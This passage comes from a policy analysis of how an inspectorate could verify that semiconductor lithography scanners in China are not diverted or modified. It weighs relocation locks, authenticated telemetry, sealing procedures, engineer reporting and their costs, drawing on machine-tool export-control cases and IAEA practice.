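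The ministry later required locks on controlled machines that dealers in some countries held in stock. CISTEC (2015), a Japanese body that advises industry on export controls, objected that the requirement would make small lathes completely uncompetitive on cost. It added that manufacturers without a local service network had to send staff from Japan just to enter a password. Neither problem would matter much for scanners, which cost far more than a lathe and already have service engineers nearby.

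Japan still seems to value the locks. Reforms from its economy ministry (2025) made machine tools fitted with them eligible for a bulk export licence to some destinations. But nobody seems to have published how often a lock has stopped a diverted machine.

The evidence on diversion is discouraging, though it tells us more about machines that lack locks than about how well locks work. C4ADS's *War Machine* (2024), an investigation by an American non-profit, infers from Russia's continued imports of used machine tools that many manufacturers don't install locks. The Kyiv Independent's *Japan finds Russian military got banned machine tools through Chinese companies* reports that Japan's economy ministry investigated in 2025 after Ukraine warned that Russia was using Japanese machines. A Ukrainian official said the ministry had found that more than 300 Tsugami lathes disappeared after their sale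 to seven Chinese companies, and that about 30 had turned up in Russia. StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025) gives these figures but doesn't say whether the lathes had locks.

Locks that detect when a machine is moved from its first factory floor might not have helped anyway, because they may do nothing if a dealer resells the machine before anyone installs it. The Insider's *Yen don't stink* found that only 4 of the 206 shipments of Tsugami equipment to Russia in 2024 were marked as used. Tsugami also makes machines in China, and a Chinese dealer offered StateWatch reporters posing as Russian buyers any machine from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary.

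This problem is smaller for scanners because the vendor usually installs them, so a lock would have a known starting point. A lock would be most useful on immersion machines, which are easier to move than EUV machines.

China would want to know who held the code for unlocking a machine after a move. A relocation lock is less threatening than ASML's reported ability to shut down EUV machines remotely, since it does nothing until the owner moves the machine. But if ASML alone held the code, the Dutch or American government could order the company to withhold it after a legitimate move. The inspectorate could hold the code instead and promise to release it within a few days of confirming the new address.

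Miller and Schneider, in *How to Stop Our High-Tech Equipment from Arming Russia and China*, want governments to require tamperproof location tracking in chipmaking equipment and machine tools, ideally with automatic shutdown. They point out that the two US export-control officers in China average 55 site visits a year, which covers about 1% of licences. Companies often have more than 100 days between the request for a visit and the visit. Such a device would at least work during that wait, but fitting one to the 300 or more immersion scanners already in China would need the cooperation of the fabs that own them.

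### Data that inspectors can authenticate

Telemetry could save more work than any other role because it shows what a scanner did between visits. The alternative is to keep inspectors in the fab around the clock. Staffing one such post at each of 50 fabs would take about 225 people and, at €200,000 each, cost €45 million a year, compared with €26 million for the whole programme in the earlier model.

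If the inspectorate instead spent €50,000 per scanner on sealed sensors and data links that lasted ten years, equipping 650 scanners would cost about €3.3 million a year. The €50,000 is a guess, and retrofits could cost far more, but even at ten times that price they would be cheaper than permanent posts.

Much of the technology exists. Finch and colleagues list an IAEA system that collects data from field instruments in real time and protects it with public-key cryptography. They also list a uranium-cylinder weighing system that the IAEA owns outright. A chip inspectorate could own one simple instrument, such as a power meter on each scanner, and check its readings against the vendor's exposure counts.

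An independent check like this would guard against the vendor as well as the operator. According to Toki and Lieggi (2008), the leaders of Mitutoyo, a Japanese maker of measuring equipment, avoided export licensing by using software that made its products look less accurate than they were. King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer* (2015) covers another supplier that broke export rules. An inspectorate should therefore test the vendor's software before relying on it. It would also have to keep the sensors under its own seals, as the IAEA's joint-use rules require.

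Service logs are easier to protect. Each night, ASML could send the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of every new log entry, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the entry, and keep the entries themselves. Months later, an inspector could choose a few dates at random, read those entries, and check them against their fingerprints. A match would show that nobody had changed those entries since ASML sent the fingerprints, though the engineer might have written something false in the first place.

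Chipmakers would still worry about revealing their output and about anyone sending commands back to the scanner. A one-way link, which physically cannot carry data into the fab, would prevent such commands. Giving the inspectorate only a monthly total for each scanner would reduce the worry about output but not remove it. An operator could still cut the link and blame a fault, so the treaty would need to set a deadline for repairs and let inspectors visit if the fab missed it.

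### Visiting while the machine is open

Checking for missing or altered modules means opening the scanner, which stops production. If each check took four hours and a stopped machine cost €2,000 a minute, the chipmaker would lose €480,000 each time. Opening a tenth of the 650 machines once a year would cost chipmakers about €31 million, more than the inspection programme itself.

Inspectors could avoid nearly all of this cost by timing their visits to planned maintenance. Similarly, under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can ask a state for details of a plant's operations that would make inspections more effective or efficient, though the state can decline. For example, up-to-date figures on transfers of nuclear material could help the IAEA schedule random inspections.

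The inspector sees the machine directly, so the engineer's honesty hardly matters. The inspectorate only has to confirm the service date, which it can do from the service order. Because the operator also knows the date, inspectors should still make some visits at random times, with the right to open at least a few machines.

In a Chinese fab with 30 immersion scanners, each serviced for three days every six months, a four-day inspection at a random time would overlap with about one service. Four inspections a year would let inspectors look inside about four of the 30 machines without stopping any. If they knew the schedule, they could choose weeks with more services.

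ASML itself might object to this role, because its most valuable secrets are inside its scanners. It could cover sensitive parts, as long as inspectors could still check that the declared modules were there.

### Sealing one scanner, step by step

Seals could protect the inside of a scanner between services. Suppose an inspector has sealed the panel over the wafer stage of an immersion scanner in China, so that nobody can replace the stage without breaking the seal. An ASML engineer now needs to open the panel for the six-monthly service, but no inspector is at the fab.

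1. ASML tells the inspectorate the date. A locked and sealed cabinet at the fab already holds the inspectorate's camera and a stock of numbered seals. The inspectorate has photographed the unique surface pattern of each one.
2. On the day, an inspector in a regional office connects to the camera and reads out a random word. The engineer writes it on a card and keeps it in view, which shows that the video isn't an old recording.
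3. The engineer walks from a fixed marker in the fab to the scanner without a break in the video, then shows the whole machine, its serial number and the old seal.
4. The inspector compares the seal with its photograph and asks the engineer to cut it off. The engineer bags it for the inspectorate's laboratory.
5. The inspector picks two modules at random. The engineer shows their serial numbers, which the inspector checks against the state's declaration and ASML's parts records. The engineer also shows the exposure count.
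6. When the service ends three days later, the inspector picks two more modules, then chooses a new seal by number. The engineer fits it, pulls on it, and shows it close up.
7. At the next quarterly visit, an inspector examines the new seal in person and replaces it.

This arrangement follows the IAEA's rule that an operator may apply or remove a given seal, but not both. The engineer removes a seal that an inspector applied, then applies a new one that an inspector later removes.

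The weak point is the three days between steps 4 and 6, when the panel is open. A dishonest engineer could let the fab fit an undeclared part that didn't carry a serial number, or put a false number on one that did. The engineer and the fab could also stage the video at a different machine. But they would have to fake evidence that the inspectorate keeps, knowing that an inspector would examine the scanner within months, which is much riskier than failing to mention something.

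The possible saving is fairly large. The model has about 336 immersion scanners in China, so two sessions a year for each would total 672. If each session replaced that quarter's inspection, inspectors would avoid about 605 days of in-person work. Each session would still need about a quarter of a day of their time, which leaves 437 days saved, worth about €1.7 million at the avoidable rate. The engineers' time and the cameras might offset €0.3 million of that.

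This is an upper estimate because a camera shows less than an inspector would see, and because inspectors visiting the fab's other machines would make shorter trips rather than fewer. Even so, engineers working on the same machines would save only about 76 days if they reported 90% of what they noticed.

In a simpler proposal, CISTEC and the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (2021) asked Japan's economy ministry not to treat an unauthorised move as a breach if the machine's lock had disabled it. As proof, exporters would send three photographs showing the whole machine, the lock's status and the serial number. Photographs alone would not be enough evidence for a treaty, because the fab could take them before restarting the machine.

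The chipmaker would have to accept a camera in its clean room, though it could first cover nearby screens and machines. Chinese law would also have to permit the video to leave the country.

### Engineers who report or inspect

Asking engineers to report "anything suspicious" would leave them guessing. A treaty could instead give them a short form to complete after every service:

- Does the serial number match the work order?
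- Is the seal intact?
- Are any modules missing?
- Are there parts that the vendor didn't supply?
- What is the exposure count?

Every engineer would file the form even when nothing was wrong. States do something similar under the Additional Protocol, where the IAEA asks for a "nothing to declare" entry if a nuclear site hasn't changed. An engineer who wanted to hide a violation would then have to lie in writing instead of staying silent.

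Banks offer a precedent for making a company report on its own customers. American banks must report suspicious transactions and may not tell the customer about the report. The law protects them from being sued over these reports. Miller and Schneider argue that big fines pushed banks to invest in compliance, and that toolmakers need similar pressure because they may prefer not to know too much about their customers. But banks now file more than four million of these reports a year, partly because a needless report costs them less than a missed one. Fines for engineers' silence could also lead to needless reports, which is another reason to keep the form short and factual.

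A vendor's local staff also may not follow its policy. DMG Mori (2024), a German-Japanese toolmaker, says it checks for misuse when it sells machines, services them and supplies parts. But it admits that a few employees who remained in Moscow after it pulled out of Russia sold 122 machines without the knowledge of authorised management.

Deputising engineers would go further, because the inspectorate would accept their findings as its own. In shipping, governments similarly authorise private classification societies to survey ships on their behalf, although shipowners pay for the surveys. Port inspectors recheck some of the ships, and a group of mostly European port authorities publishes a ranking of the societies by how their ships perform.

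A chip inspectorate could recheck deputies' work in the same way, but it would then need to keep many of the inspectors the deputies were meant to replace. It also couldn't replace ASML if the results were poor, since only ASML's engineers know its EUV machines well. The host state would probably demand a veto over each deputy, as states have over IAEA inspectors. It would be simpler to hire former service engineers as full-time inspectors and keep them away from fabs they used to service. The programme in the model needs only about 47 inspectors.

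### What the safeguards would cost

In the earlier model, the reporting scheme saves at most about €4 million a year if engineers report 90% of the violations they notice, so any safeguard that costs more than this cancels the saving. The unit costs below are assumptions.

| Safeguard | Extra cost a year | Does it cancel the saving? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A central fund pays 1,000 engineers' salaries of €100,000 | €100 million | Yes |
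| A central fund pays only for time spent on reports | None, already in the scheme | No |
| Inspectors recheck seals, serial numbers and counts at random | Little, if they visit anyway | No |
| Inspectors reopen machines to recheck the inside | €480,000 per machine, paid by the chipmaker | Yes |
| Engineers move to another fab every three years, at €30,000 a move | €10 million | Yes |
| A second engineer of another nationality joins each service in China | €2 million | Yes, for those machines |
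| Legal immunity for reports | Almost none | No |
| A protected reporting channel | None, already in the scheme | No |

Central payment helped in the Gujarat trial, but auditing was the auditors' whole job at each plant, while reporting would be a small part of a service engineer's job. A fund that paid only for the reports would be affordable, but ASML would still decide which engineers to promote.

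Rotating engineers between fabs adds moving expenses and wastes their familiarity with particular machines. Travelling installation crews already move between fabs, so they could take part without either drawback.

Mixed crews in China would need about 2,000 extra engineer-days a year, at €1,000 each, to protect reports that save 76 inspector-days. They wouldn't save money, but they might still be worth paying for if China would otherwise refuse the scheme.

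Immunity for reports is cheap, but it wouldn't protect an engineer from an unrelated charge.

The reporting channel has a different weakness, which is that an inspection can expose the engineer who prompted it. Only two or three engineers may have worked on a given scanner, so encrypting a report won't hide its source if an inspector goes straight to that machine. Random inspections hide the source better, especially if they are frequent. If inspectors always check a reported machine and also check 90% of the others, an operator learns almost nothing from seeing them at the scanner it has altered. If they check only 30% of the others, seeing them there more than triples the operator's estimate of the odds that someone reported it. An inspectorate that cut its own visits because engineers were reporting would therefore make those engineers easier to identify.
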